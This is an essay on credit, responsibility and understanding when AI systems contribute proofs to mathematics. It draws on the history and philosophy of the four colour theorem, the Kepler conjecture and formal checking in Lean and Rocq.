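# Credit, authorship and understanding when AI contributes to mathematical research

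## Proof, authorship and computer checking in mathematics

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms (starting assumptions) and theorems already proved. For most of history, people found, wrote and checked every proof themselves. Since the 1970s, computers have carried out long calculations in some proofs, and philosophers have disputed whether such proofs give the same kind of knowledge as those people check themselves. In 2026, AI systems found complete proofs of famous open problems, some written as computer code that no person has read in full. Mathematicians now disagree about who deserves credit for these results, who is responsible for errors, and what a theorem is worth to people who cannot explain why it is true. The last question also applies to any science in which people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot follow.

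### The two jobs of a proof

A proof certifies that a statement is true, but not every proof shows why it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* traces this distinction to Aristotle.

Adding up the odd numbers in order gives the totals 1, 4, 9, 16, which are all squares. The general claim is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Since the nth odd number is 2n − 1, a mathematician would write this as 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

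One proof uses induction, which means proving the first case and then proving that each case leads to the next. For n = 1 the claim is 1 = 1², which is true. If the claim holds for some number n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)², so the claim holds for n + 1 as well. It holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on. A reader who follows the argument can be certain of the result, but needs the answer n² before starting and learns little about where it came from.

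The other proof is a picture of nested squares:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The single 1 is a square of side one. Three 2s wrap around it to make a square of side two, five 3s make a square of side three, and seven 4s a square of side four. Enlarging a square of side n always takes n new cells along one edge, n along another and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 in all, and this is the next odd number. The odd numbers are the borders that turn each square into the next, so of course they add up to squares. (The drawing stops at four. It works as a proof only because the reader can see that the same border fits a square of any size.)

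The border is also present in the induction, as the line of algebra that turns n² + 2n + 1 into (n + 1)². The two proofs differ in how much a reader takes away, and philosophers disagree about which proofs explain their theorems. Some deny that proofs by induction explain anything. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, rebut one argument for that view and argue, with qualifications, that such proofs can explain. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof explains when it depends on a property that singles out the thing the theorem is about, a test that the picture passes rather well. In 1981, Philip Kitcher looked instead to whole theories, which he held explain more when they derive many results from few patterns of argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later philosophers found cases that fit neither account.

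Mathematicians want proofs that explain why a theorem is true, since they keep publishing new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. The topologist William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. He compared a bare list of theorems to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people make and then find they did not really want.

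Understanding a proof also helps mathematicians prove other things. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers by constructing a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. Kurt Gödel later used the same technique to prove his first incompleteness theorem. Knowing only that Cantor's theorem was true would not have helped him. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) applies this reasoning to 372 AI-written papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. He expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in these papers, if and when they understand them.

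### How mathematicians give credit

Credit in mathematics depends on priority. The first person to prove a theorem gets the citations, and sometimes the theorem is named after them, while someone who finishes the same proof a month later usually gets much less credit. Thurston borrowed an idea from two colleagues, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, that credit for theorems is a common currency among mathematicians, who constantly judge one another in letters of recommendation, hiring, promotion and prizes. He thought this currency did harm because people who prove theorems rely on what they have learned from others, much as the players who score in football rely on their team.

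Thurston gave an example from his own career. As a young man, he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were advising students to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Plenty of good questions remained, but newcomers found his papers hard to learn from, and his colleagues wanted to understand the subject and earn credit for theorems of their own, not just be given answers. Mathematicians therefore have some reason to worry that an AI that proves theorems quickly could also drive people out of a field.

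Claiming a theorem without proving it can discourage others from working on the proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that somebody younger would work it out properly. He now thinks his claim left nobody else with a reason to write it up.

In most fields of mathematics, coauthors list their names alphabetically. In laboratory sciences, the first and last places have a special meaning, and a modest contribution can earn a place in the middle. Mathematics does not rank authors in this way, and smaller contributions are credited in the acknowledgements or the bibliography. This works well enough for people who have talked a problem through together and could not say afterwards who had which idea. But it leaves no obvious place for a contributor that supplied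 only one decisive idea.

An informal code limits the race for priority. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which protests a Caltech event where participants would prompt language models to solve open problems, says that mathematicians take care not to overtake colleagues who have almost finished a proof. The letter accuses AI companies of ignoring that code and of leaving mathematicians to verify, explain or refute the announced results without pay or credit. It is a polemic, but Terence Tao supports its point about unrewarded work in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), where he writes that referees already work voluntarily and largely without credit. More fundamentally, Tao expects journals, priority conventions, hiring criteria and prizes, which all date from a time when proofs were scarce, to work badly once proofs are abundant.

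People who sign a paper also take responsibility for it: they vouch for the proof, name the earlier work it draws on, answer readers' questions, and repair or withdraw the paper if somebody finds a mistake. When the same people have the ideas and write them down, nobody needs to distinguish credit from responsibility. AI separates the two, because a model can supply every idea in a proof but can't be held to account as a colleague would be, while the person who typed the prompt can sign a paper without being able to defend it. Tao describes this happening on a website that collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The site has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for, and several of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so.

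As a remedy, he proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert talk about it. This rule tests whether they can take responsibility for the result, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit, since a person could pass by carefully studying a proof that a model had found.

### Formal proof, Lean and mathlib

Proofs in papers are informal. They leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. In Thurston's view, they are reliable mainly because experts think critically about the ideas, not because anyone checks each inference. A formal proof includes every step, as a sequence of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule.

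A formal proof can be much longer than an informal one. In algebra, a group is a set with an operation resembling multiplication, and a neutral element is one that leaves every other element unchanged when combined with it. A group has only one neutral element. The informal proof of this takes one line: if e and f are both neutral, then ef = e because f is neutral, and ef = f because e is neutral, so e = f. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the formal version at about 30 lines.

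Nobody wants to write a research proof that way by hand, so mathematicians use proof assistants, programs that fill in routine steps and check the whole. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, name Lean, Rocq and Isabelle as examples. Most recent formal proofs are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a checker. In Lean, the induction about odd numbers looks like this:

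```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem that, for every natural number n, the numbers 2i + 1, with i running from 0 to n − 1, add up to n². The rest is the proof, with one case for zero and one for the step from n to n + 1. The words "simp", "rw" and "ring" call small programs that work out routine steps, such as school algebra in the case of "ring".

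Lean expands these lines into a full formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that contains little besides the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. It applies the same test whether a careful professor or an error-prone language model wrote the five lines. A small kernel is also easier to inspect, and programmers have written independent versions that can recheck the proof in case one checker is faulty.

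The names beginning with "Finset" come from mathlib, the shared library of formal definitions and theorems for Lean. An author who needs prime numbers or integrals takes them from mathlib instead of building them up from the axioms. Many people have written mathlib, including some who are not professional mathematicians. Commelin and colleagues want licences that protect such libraries from unrestricted commercial use without attribution.

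A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the kernel works correctly. According to Tao, the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

But the kernel cannot establish that the formal statement means what readers take it to mean. Take the odd numbers again. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention 0 − 1 equals 0. If someone writes the odd numbers as 2i − 1 and sums them from i = 0 to n over the natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that the total is n². In ordinary arithmetic the term for i = 0 is −1, so the total is n² − 1. The proof is valid, but the formula has a different meaning in Lean than in ordinary arithmetic, and only somebody who knows both can notice.

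Comparing a formal statement with the original research problem takes an expert, because the problem may depend on dozens of definitions. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined OpenAI's October release four days after it appeared. They found that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

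Checking a proof by computer does not establish who deserves credit for it or whether anyone understands it. The proof assistant Lean will accept a proof whose main idea somebody published decades ago, or one that no human can explain.

### How AI takes part

The least controversial use of AI is searching the literature. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* begins with Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, browsing the list of Erdős problems one evening in October 2025. Language models have found published proofs of problems that the list still showed as open. The model's contribution in these cases is finding the forgotten paper, and credit for the proof belongs to whoever wrote it.

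In dialogue, a mathematician consults a model while working on a problem. What mathematicians ask models to do has expanded quickly. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, recalls that people first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography, rephrase a paragraph or proofread a calculation. Later they could ask it to do the calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. Gallagher calls this whole development doping. Each request looks like a small extension of the one before, but a coauthor who regularly decided what to calculate would expect to sign the paper.

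AI systems also find entire proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems by an unreleased model, Astra. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments using about $2,000 of computation in total, and people then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. People still choose the problems, decide which outputs to release and edit the text, but how much they do is often hard to tell from outside. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results in October.

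A proof's writing matters because the proof explains little if readers cannot tell where the difficulty lies. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. Readers of a human-written paper can take an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark as a sign to slow down, but a very smooth text lacks such signs.

The remaining use is formalization, the translation of an ordinary proof into Lean. Language models suit this task because Lean reports exactly where a step fails, and the model can revise the proof until the kernel accepts it. According to OpenAI, Astra formalized its August proofs after people had written them up. The same system therefore supplied the argument, helped with the prose and produced the certificate, but the people involved still had to make sure that the formal statements were the right ones.

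### The position in December 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is not quite the same as its depth, and the recent results include proofs that people reached with heavy AI assistance as well as proofs that AI systems found. Neither point much reduces the significance of such a large increase.

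Only a minority of the results are counterexamples, single objects that refute a general claim and that a fast machine might find by trying many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found about a fifth in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372). They report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company claimed progress on fewer than one in ten.

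On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 argument by Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo that language models are unlikely to prove theorems above a certain level of logical complexity, and gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem above that level.

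## The four colour theorem: knowledge from a proof no one can check by hand

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. Their proof included a computer calculation that no person could repeat by hand. Philosophers soon disagreed about whether it gave mathematical knowledge or something closer to the result of an experiment, and some now apply the same arguments to proofs by AI.

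In 1852, Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that he needed only four colours to make neighbouring counties different. Countries count as neighbours if they share a stretch of border, not just a corner, since otherwise a map cut like a pie would need as many colours as it has slices. Three colours are too few, because four countries can all touch one another. Guthrie's former teacher, Augustus De Morgan, proved that five countries cannot all do so. This doesn't prove that four colours are always enough, because a map can need more colours than the largest number of its countries that all touch one another. For example, a country surrounded by a ring of five others needs four colours, although no four of those six countries all touch one another. In their account of the problem, Appel and Haken say that many amateurs have rediscovered De Morgan's result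 and thought that it settled the matter.

### Kempe's plan and its mistake

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879 that turned out to be wrong but contained most of the ideas of the correct one. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. He wanted to show that this map cannot exist. He could assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner, because the general case follows from this case.

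He first showed that some country has at most five neighbours. If a map has F countries (counting the outside as one), E borders and V corners, then F + V = E + 2 by Euler's formula. Three borders meet at each corner and every border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Every border also has a country on each side, so the countries' neighbour counts add up to 2E. If we assign the number 6 − k to each country with k neighbours, the total is 6F − 2E. By Euler's formula, this equals 12 − 6V + 4E, which is 12 because 6V = 4E. Since the total is positive, at least one country has a positive number and therefore at most five neighbours.

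Kempe took such a country out of the map, coloured the rest with four colours and tried to put the country back. This is easy if its neighbours use only three colours. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. Kempe looked at the chain of red and blue countries connected to the red neighbour. If the blue neighbour is not in this chain, he could swap red and blue throughout it, which turns the red neighbour blue and leaves red free for the missing country. If the blue neighbour is in the chain, the chain and the missing country form a loop that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. He could then swap green and yellow in the chain of green and yellow countries connected to the green neighbour. That chain can't cross the loop, so the yellow neighbour stays yellow and green becomes free.

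Kempe made two colour exchanges at once for a country with five neighbours, and Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that one exchange can spoil the other. Although mathematicians could read Kempe's whole argument, they took 11 years to find the mistake.

### Unavoidable sets of reducible configurations

Later mathematicians tried to close the gap by looking at groups of countries instead of single ones. A configuration is a group of adjoining countries, each with a given number of neighbours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if that map cannot contain it, usually because any four-colouring of the surrounding countries extends to the configuration, sometimes after some of Kempe's exchanges. Finding an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because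 the smallest five-colour map would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain.

Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of single countries with two, three, four and five neighbours, and his proof failed only for the country with five. In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced that country with two configurations, a pair of adjacent countries with five neighbours each and a country with five neighbours next to one with six. The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch later invented a method, called discharging, that proves the new set unavoidable in a few lines.

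Heesch treated the number 6 − k as an electric charge. A pentagon has charge 1, a hexagon 0, a heptagon −1, an octagon −2 and so on. Suppose that a map has no country with fewer than five neighbours and contains neither of Wernicke's configurations. Every neighbour of a pentagon then has at least seven sides. Let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which reduces its own charge to 0. A heptagon could become positive only if it received charge from at least six pentagons, but two of those pentagons would have to touch. An octagon receives at most 8/5, which is not enough to cancel its charge of −2, and larger countries fall further short. So no country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

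Neither of Wernicke's configurations is known to be reducible, so his set didn't prove the theorem. But different rules for moving the charge give different unavoidable sets, so a mathematician can keep changing the rules until the set contains only reducible configurations.

Proving that a configuration is reducible means going through the colourings of the ring of countries around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a diamond of four pentagons. Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that the ring around the diamond has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after colours are exchanged. But a ring of ten countries has 2,461 such colourings, and a ring of 14 has 199,291.

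### What Appel, Haken and the computer did

Heesch expected an unavoidable set of about 10,000 reducible configurations. In the 1960s Karl Dürre wrote a program to test them for him, but Heesch struggled to get enough computer time. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven laboratory, discovered that the theorem would follow if a particular configuration were reducible by exchanges alone. Heesch recognized it as one he had listed as reducible in this way. Shimamoto asked for a new check, and after 26 hours the computer showed that it was not, so Heesch's list contained at least one mistake.

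Other mathematicians were collecting reducible configurations, hoping to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Appel and Haken, who began work in 1972, instead built an unavoidable set from configurations that looked likely to be reducible, and left the testing until late. They wrote a program to carry out the discharging and improved it over two years of runs. They recall that by 1975 it was combining the tricks they had programmed into it in ways that were often cleverer than anything they would have tried.

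Appel and Haken's final proof does not include their discharging program, though the program sounds like an early case of a machine contributing ideas. At the end of 1975 the method needed structural changes, and they found it easier to abandon the program and do the discharging by hand. In the published proof, people did the part that called for judgement, using 487 rules for moving charge and analysing about 10,000 neighbourhoods. The computer tested whether configurations were reducible. If a test took more than 90 minutes on one machine, or 30 on a faster one, Appel and Haken gave up on the configuration and looked for others to replace it.

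They finished in June 1976, after 1,200 hours on three computers. The first version had 1,936 configurations, which they cut to 1,482 for publication by removing repeats and any configuration that contained another on the list. According to Wilson, they estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

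Appel's daughter Laurel read 700 pages of the handwritten part and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but about 50 herself, and fixing the rest took five days. Haken drew confidence from how easily the proof could be repaired. Shimamoto's attempt had depended on a single configuration, but if one failed in this proof, Haken and Appel could find others to replace it.

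The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* sent the discharging part of the proof to Jean Mayer, who went through it step by step with Appel. It sent the reducibility part to Frank Allaire, who had been only months away from a proof of his own. Appel and Haken report that the referees checked the calculations by running an independent program.

Mathematicians divided the credit in the usual way. Appel and Haken wrote the paper on discharging, and John Koch, a graduate student who had written programs for the reducibility tests, was their co-author on the other. Heesch, who had wanted to solve the problem for forty years, was not an author, although the method was essentially his. John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) credits him with the outline that all existing proofs follow.

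### A divided audience

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, the audience applauded politely. Many of them disliked the computer's role, and some hoped the printouts contained an error. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) quotes the mathematician Ellen Gethner on a typical worry, that a power surge might have made the computer miss the one configuration that would have ruined the proof.

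People also doubted the part of the proof done by hand. Appel later described the audience's reaction when Haken's son gave a talk on the proof at Berkeley. According to his account, repeated in Secco and Pereira's *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), listeners over forty did not believe that a computer proof could be correct, while those under forty did not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation could be correct.

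One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, because they could no longer be the first to solve it, and so a decent proof might never be found. His complaint was about priority, and it applies equally when a rival or an AI solves a problem first.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies of 1980

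The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof had changed what mathematics is. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification comes from reasoning alone, and empirical if it depends on experience. Mathematics had been the standard example of a priori knowledge. Tymoczko's argument, as Secco and Pereira and other philosophers reconstruct it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians traditionally expect to be able to survey a proof, which means going through it and checking it.
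2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four colour theorem, because nobody could carry out the reducibility calculations in a lifetime.
3. People therefore accept these calculations only because they believe that carefully written programs reliably give true results.
4. That belief rests on experience with machines, just as trust in a laboratory instrument does.
5. Knowledge that depends on such a belief is empirical.

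Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians do know the four colour theorem, but partly through an experiment, and that the concept of proof must change to allow experimental evidence.

He was plainly right that nobody can check the calculations by hand. But Secco and Pereira point out that he used "survey" in two senses, sometimes for checking every step and sometimes for taking in the whole argument. They borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps are enough. Mathematicians can survey the four colour proof globally, since anyone who has followed the definitions above can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem. They cannot survey the calculations locally. (The opposite also happens: a student may check every line of a proof and have no idea what the plan was.)

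The more doubtful step is the one from the length of the calculation to a belief about machines. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof:

1. Whether an argument is a proof depends on whether its steps are valid, and not on who can follow them.
2. The program used the same methods of proof that people use.
3. The chance of an error is a reason to doubt that the proof is correct. It does not make a correct proof into a new kind of proof.

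On this view, Appel and Haken produced a proof in the old sense, and only the way of checking it was new. Teller compared it to a complicated proof by a good mathematician, which remains an ordinary proof even if Teller himself cannot follow it. This counts against the claim that the concept of proof must change, but it doesn't answer Tymoczko's point about knowledge. Tymoczko could agree that the proof is ordinary and still insist that people's only reason to think it correct is their experience with computers.

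Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, attacked the supposed novelty:

1. Traditional proofs often contain calculations.
2. Anyone who accepts such a calculation relies on the person who did it having been competent and having made no slips.
3. If relying on a computer in this way makes a theorem empirical, then relying on a person does so too.

They accepted that calculation brings an empirical element into proof and concluded that mathematics had always contained one. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that 1976 was a sharp break. But a reader who is sure that long multiplication gives a priori knowledge can take the same comparison as a reason to think that Appel and Haken's computer gave it too, so the comparison alone doesn't settle whether calculation is empirical.

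There is also a practical difference, since someone who doubts a column of figures can add it up again, but nobody can redo 1,200 hours of computation by hand. Appel answered in 1984 that a doubtful reader could write a program and rerun the calculation, and he called such proofs "easily replicable". Allaire, as a referee, had already done much the same. A rerun gives very good grounds for confidence, but they are the kind Tymoczko had in mind, since scientists also repeat experiments.

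Secco and Pereira describe a position between these, which Dag Prawitz defended in 2008. Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem established by a large computation is known only from experience, but denied that this makes it less certain, since a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. This seems right, and it leaves less to dispute. Kempe's proof, which was short and readable but false, had already shown that whether knowledge is a priori is a separate question from how likely it is to be wrong.

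### Burge on memory, testimony and computers

Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998, in a paper called *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. His argument starts from memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof wonders whether she has already established some lemma, remembers that she has, and carries on. She has not tested her memory first, and "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of her theorem. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, set out the argument and defend it. In steps:

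1. People are entitled to rely on the resources through which they reason, such as memory, without first proving them reliable, as long as they have no reason for doubt.
2. Relying on such a resource does not turn an a priori justification into an empirical one.
3. Appel and Haken's computer was a resource of this kind, because it carried out their own reasoning for them.
4. They had no reason to think that it was malfunctioning.

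So they knew the theorem a priori, though later evidence could have overturned that knowledge. Burge thinks a thermometer is different because trusting it relies on more than reasoning.

Burge held a similar view of testimony, or knowledge gained from what other people say. He thought people may accept an intelligible statement by someone else unless they have a reason not to. If they could not, very few people would know the four colour theorem, since hardly anyone has run the programs. Most mathematicians rely on the word of Appel and Haken, the referees, or a textbook author who relied on them in turn.

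The argument is most convincing where nobody has a specific reason for doubt. In 1976 many people had such reasons, including possible hardware faults, possible programming errors and the failure of Shimamoto's configuration five years earlier. The entitlement is not enough to settle doubts like these, so somebody has to test the machine or write a second program. Duede and Davey reply that such tests only establish that the computer is the right sort of device, and that the justification for the theorem remains the reasoning the computer carries out. One can make that distinction, but the theorem would then count as a priori for a trusting reader and look much more empirical for a sceptic who needed Allaire's rerun to be convinced.

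Comparing the computer to a speaker also leaves out responsibility. If a colleague's lemma turns out to be false, we can ask her what went wrong. When Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, found a mistake in the four colour proof, it was Haken who spent two weeks correcting it.

### Opaque models and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey ask whether Burge's argument also covers modern AI. They think it covered Appel and Haken's program because the program was transparent, meaning that its authors knew the procedure and could see how the code carried it out. In principle, they could have said at any moment which case the machine was working on and what it was doing. A trained neural network lacks this transparency. Its designers understand the training procedure, but nobody can look at the finished model's enormous number of numerical settings and read off the rules it uses to turn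 a question into an answer.

Burge had discussed a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anybody to follow. If she has always been right, people have good inductive grounds to believe her, but they don't share in her reasoning. Duede and Davey put language models in her position. Their argument then goes on to find a way around the problem:

1. A computer's output gives a priori knowledge directly only if people understand what the computer is doing.
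2. People do not understand in this sense what a language model is doing.
3. A model can nevertheless write out a formal proof.
4. A transparent proof checker can go through that proof in the way a person would, however long it is.
5. The checker's report gives a priori knowledge that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true.

People can check a short output themselves. Duede and Davey give the example of cap sets, sets of points in a grid with three positions in each direction, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until a language model helped to write a program that constructed one with 512. Mathematicians could verify the 512 points, so it did not matter how the model got there. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone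 to check by hand.

The 1976 program tested whether configurations are reducible. Duede and Davey instead describe it as checking that 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. Their main argument still holds, because the reducibility test is just as mechanical, but one of their examples fails. They imagine a neural network that refutes the theorem by identifying one of the graphs as impossible to colour. A configuration that fails the reducibility test does not refute the theorem, and when one failed, Appel and Haken looked for a replacement.

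The claim that opacity blocks a priori knowledge is harder to defend. Nobody knows what procedure a colleague's brain follows either, yet people accept her word for a lemma. Duede and Davey could answer that her explanations make her reasoning intelligible, but language models write explanations too. So opacity alone cannot distinguish the model from the colleague. Her training, her record and her accountability for mistakes probably matter more, and people learn about most of these from experience.

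The argument for the checker is stronger, and it doesn't really depend on Burge. A reader who sides with Tymoczko will regard the checker as one more instrument, but a small and well-tested one. Both sides should therefore prefer a checked proof to a model's unchecked output. Most readers will not have inspected the checker and will rely on the testimony of people who have. They also need someone to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem.

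### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

Referees could not fully check the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, and his student Samuel Ferguson handled one of the hardest cases. Hales reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, much as Heesch had proposed for maps. A denser packing would have to contain a cluster of balls whose arrangement matched one of about 5,000 graphs, and a computer ruled these out by solving large numbers of optimization problems. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

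The *Annals of Mathematics* sent Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in future either. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

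A referee normally says that a proof is correct or has a gap. Here twelve experts gave a degree of confidence, as scientists do for a measurement. Tymoczko's description fits them well, and better than it fits the four colour referees, who had rerun the calculations with their own program. But the Kepler referees were limited by the amount of work and the time they had, not by any principle about machines. More labour or better tools could have completed the check, and Hales set out to provide both.

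### What later checking changed

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. Wilson reports that their main concern was the discharging, which Appel and Haken had done by hand and nobody had independently checked in full, rather than the computer's work. The mistake Schmidt found was in the discharging too. The machine calculations, which Tymoczko had doubted, held up better than the pages a patient person could check. Robertson and his colleagues found their own proof, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and had a computer check both halves.

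In 2004 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem, based on theirs, in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). The proof was about 60,000 lines long. He first had to define "map" and "four-colourable" precisely enough for the program to use. With the formal proof, readers had to trust Coq's kernel and Gonthier's definitions, which are short enough for people to read, instead of a collection of special-purpose programs.

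In 2003, Hales started a project to formalize his own proof. As part of it, Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer and Paula Schultz checked his list of graphs. They confirmed that the list was complete but longer than necessary, and reduced it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771. The project finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The paper describing it appeared in 2017 with 22 authors, who earned authorship for checking a known theorem.

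Both formal proofs confirmed theorems that most experts already believed. They brought confidence much closer to certainty than the referees' 99% and ended serious dispute about whether the results were established. *Intuition and Observation* uses these two theorems to illustrate a common view that a formal proof settles a conjecture even for people who find the proof unsatisfying in other ways.

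### Knowing that four colours suffice and understanding why

Thurston used the four colour theorem as an example in his 1994 essay, which argued that mathematicians produce understanding. He thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof.

Someone knows that a theorem is true if they have good enough grounds for believing it. To understand why it is true, they also need to see what the result depends on, and so how it would change under different conditions. Maps on a doughnut are an example. If k is the number of neighbours a country has, the numbers 6 − k add up to 0 on a doughnut instead of 12, so some country has at most six neighbours. If we remove that country and colour the rest with seven colours, there is always a colour free for it when we put it back.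 Seven colours are therefore enough for every map on a doughnut, and a reader can see where the seven comes from. On a flat map the same reasoning gives six colours, and Heawood showed that Kempe's exchanges reduce this to five. Appel and Haken needed 1,482 configurations to get from five to four, and a reader can't see from the list why four colours are enough.

A teacher can give her pupils the knowledge that four colours suffice just by telling them, but they have to work through the ideas themselves to understand why. Tymoczko, Burge, and Duede and Davey all wrote about grounds for belief, so even if one of them is completely right, that would not answer the complaint Thurston described.

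The mathematician Ian Stewart wrote that the answer appears as "a kind of monstrous coincidence", since the only reply to why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists is that it just does. That is a little too strong, because Appel and Haken could replace almost any configuration that failed, and a real coincidence would not be so easy to repair. But nobody has a theory that predicts that these replacements would exist. Edward Swart, a mathematician who had worked on the problem, replied to such critics that if the four colour proof explains nothing, then no proof that works through a list of cases explains anything. The length of the list surely matters, though, because a reader may notice what five cases have in common but has little hope of doing so with 1,482.

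*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) connects understanding with reliability. A reader who can see a proof's strategy, and which parts matter most, has reason to think a small error can be fixed. Haken had such confidence in a proof that explained very little, so mathematicians can get it from other sources too, but those sources are less likely to give them ideas for new theorems.

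Thurston's diagnosis fits the years after 1976 better than 1976. Some early critics doubted the proof, as the Berkeley audience shows, and so did Robertson and his colleagues when they began. But mathematicians still wanted a better proof after those doubts had faded. In 1998, after he and his colleagues had proved the theorem again, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that it was "not yet fully understood". Gonthier's formal proof did not supply the missing understanding.

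In March 2026 Yuta Inoue and five colleagues posted another proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. It has 8,202 configurations, far more than Appel and Haken's, and the team labels the arguments for some of its lemmas as sketches of computer-assisted proofs. Yet mathematicians have learned more from it than its size suggests. In earlier proofs, mathematicians looked for configurations where many countries have few neighbours. Inoue and colleagues also searched the flat regions, where every country has exactly six neighbours, and found configurations that a program can reduce in large groups. For a map with n countries, this cuts the work of finding a colouring from about n² steps to about n log n. Quanta Magazine reports that the team is now using the same techniques on doughnuts and other surfaces.

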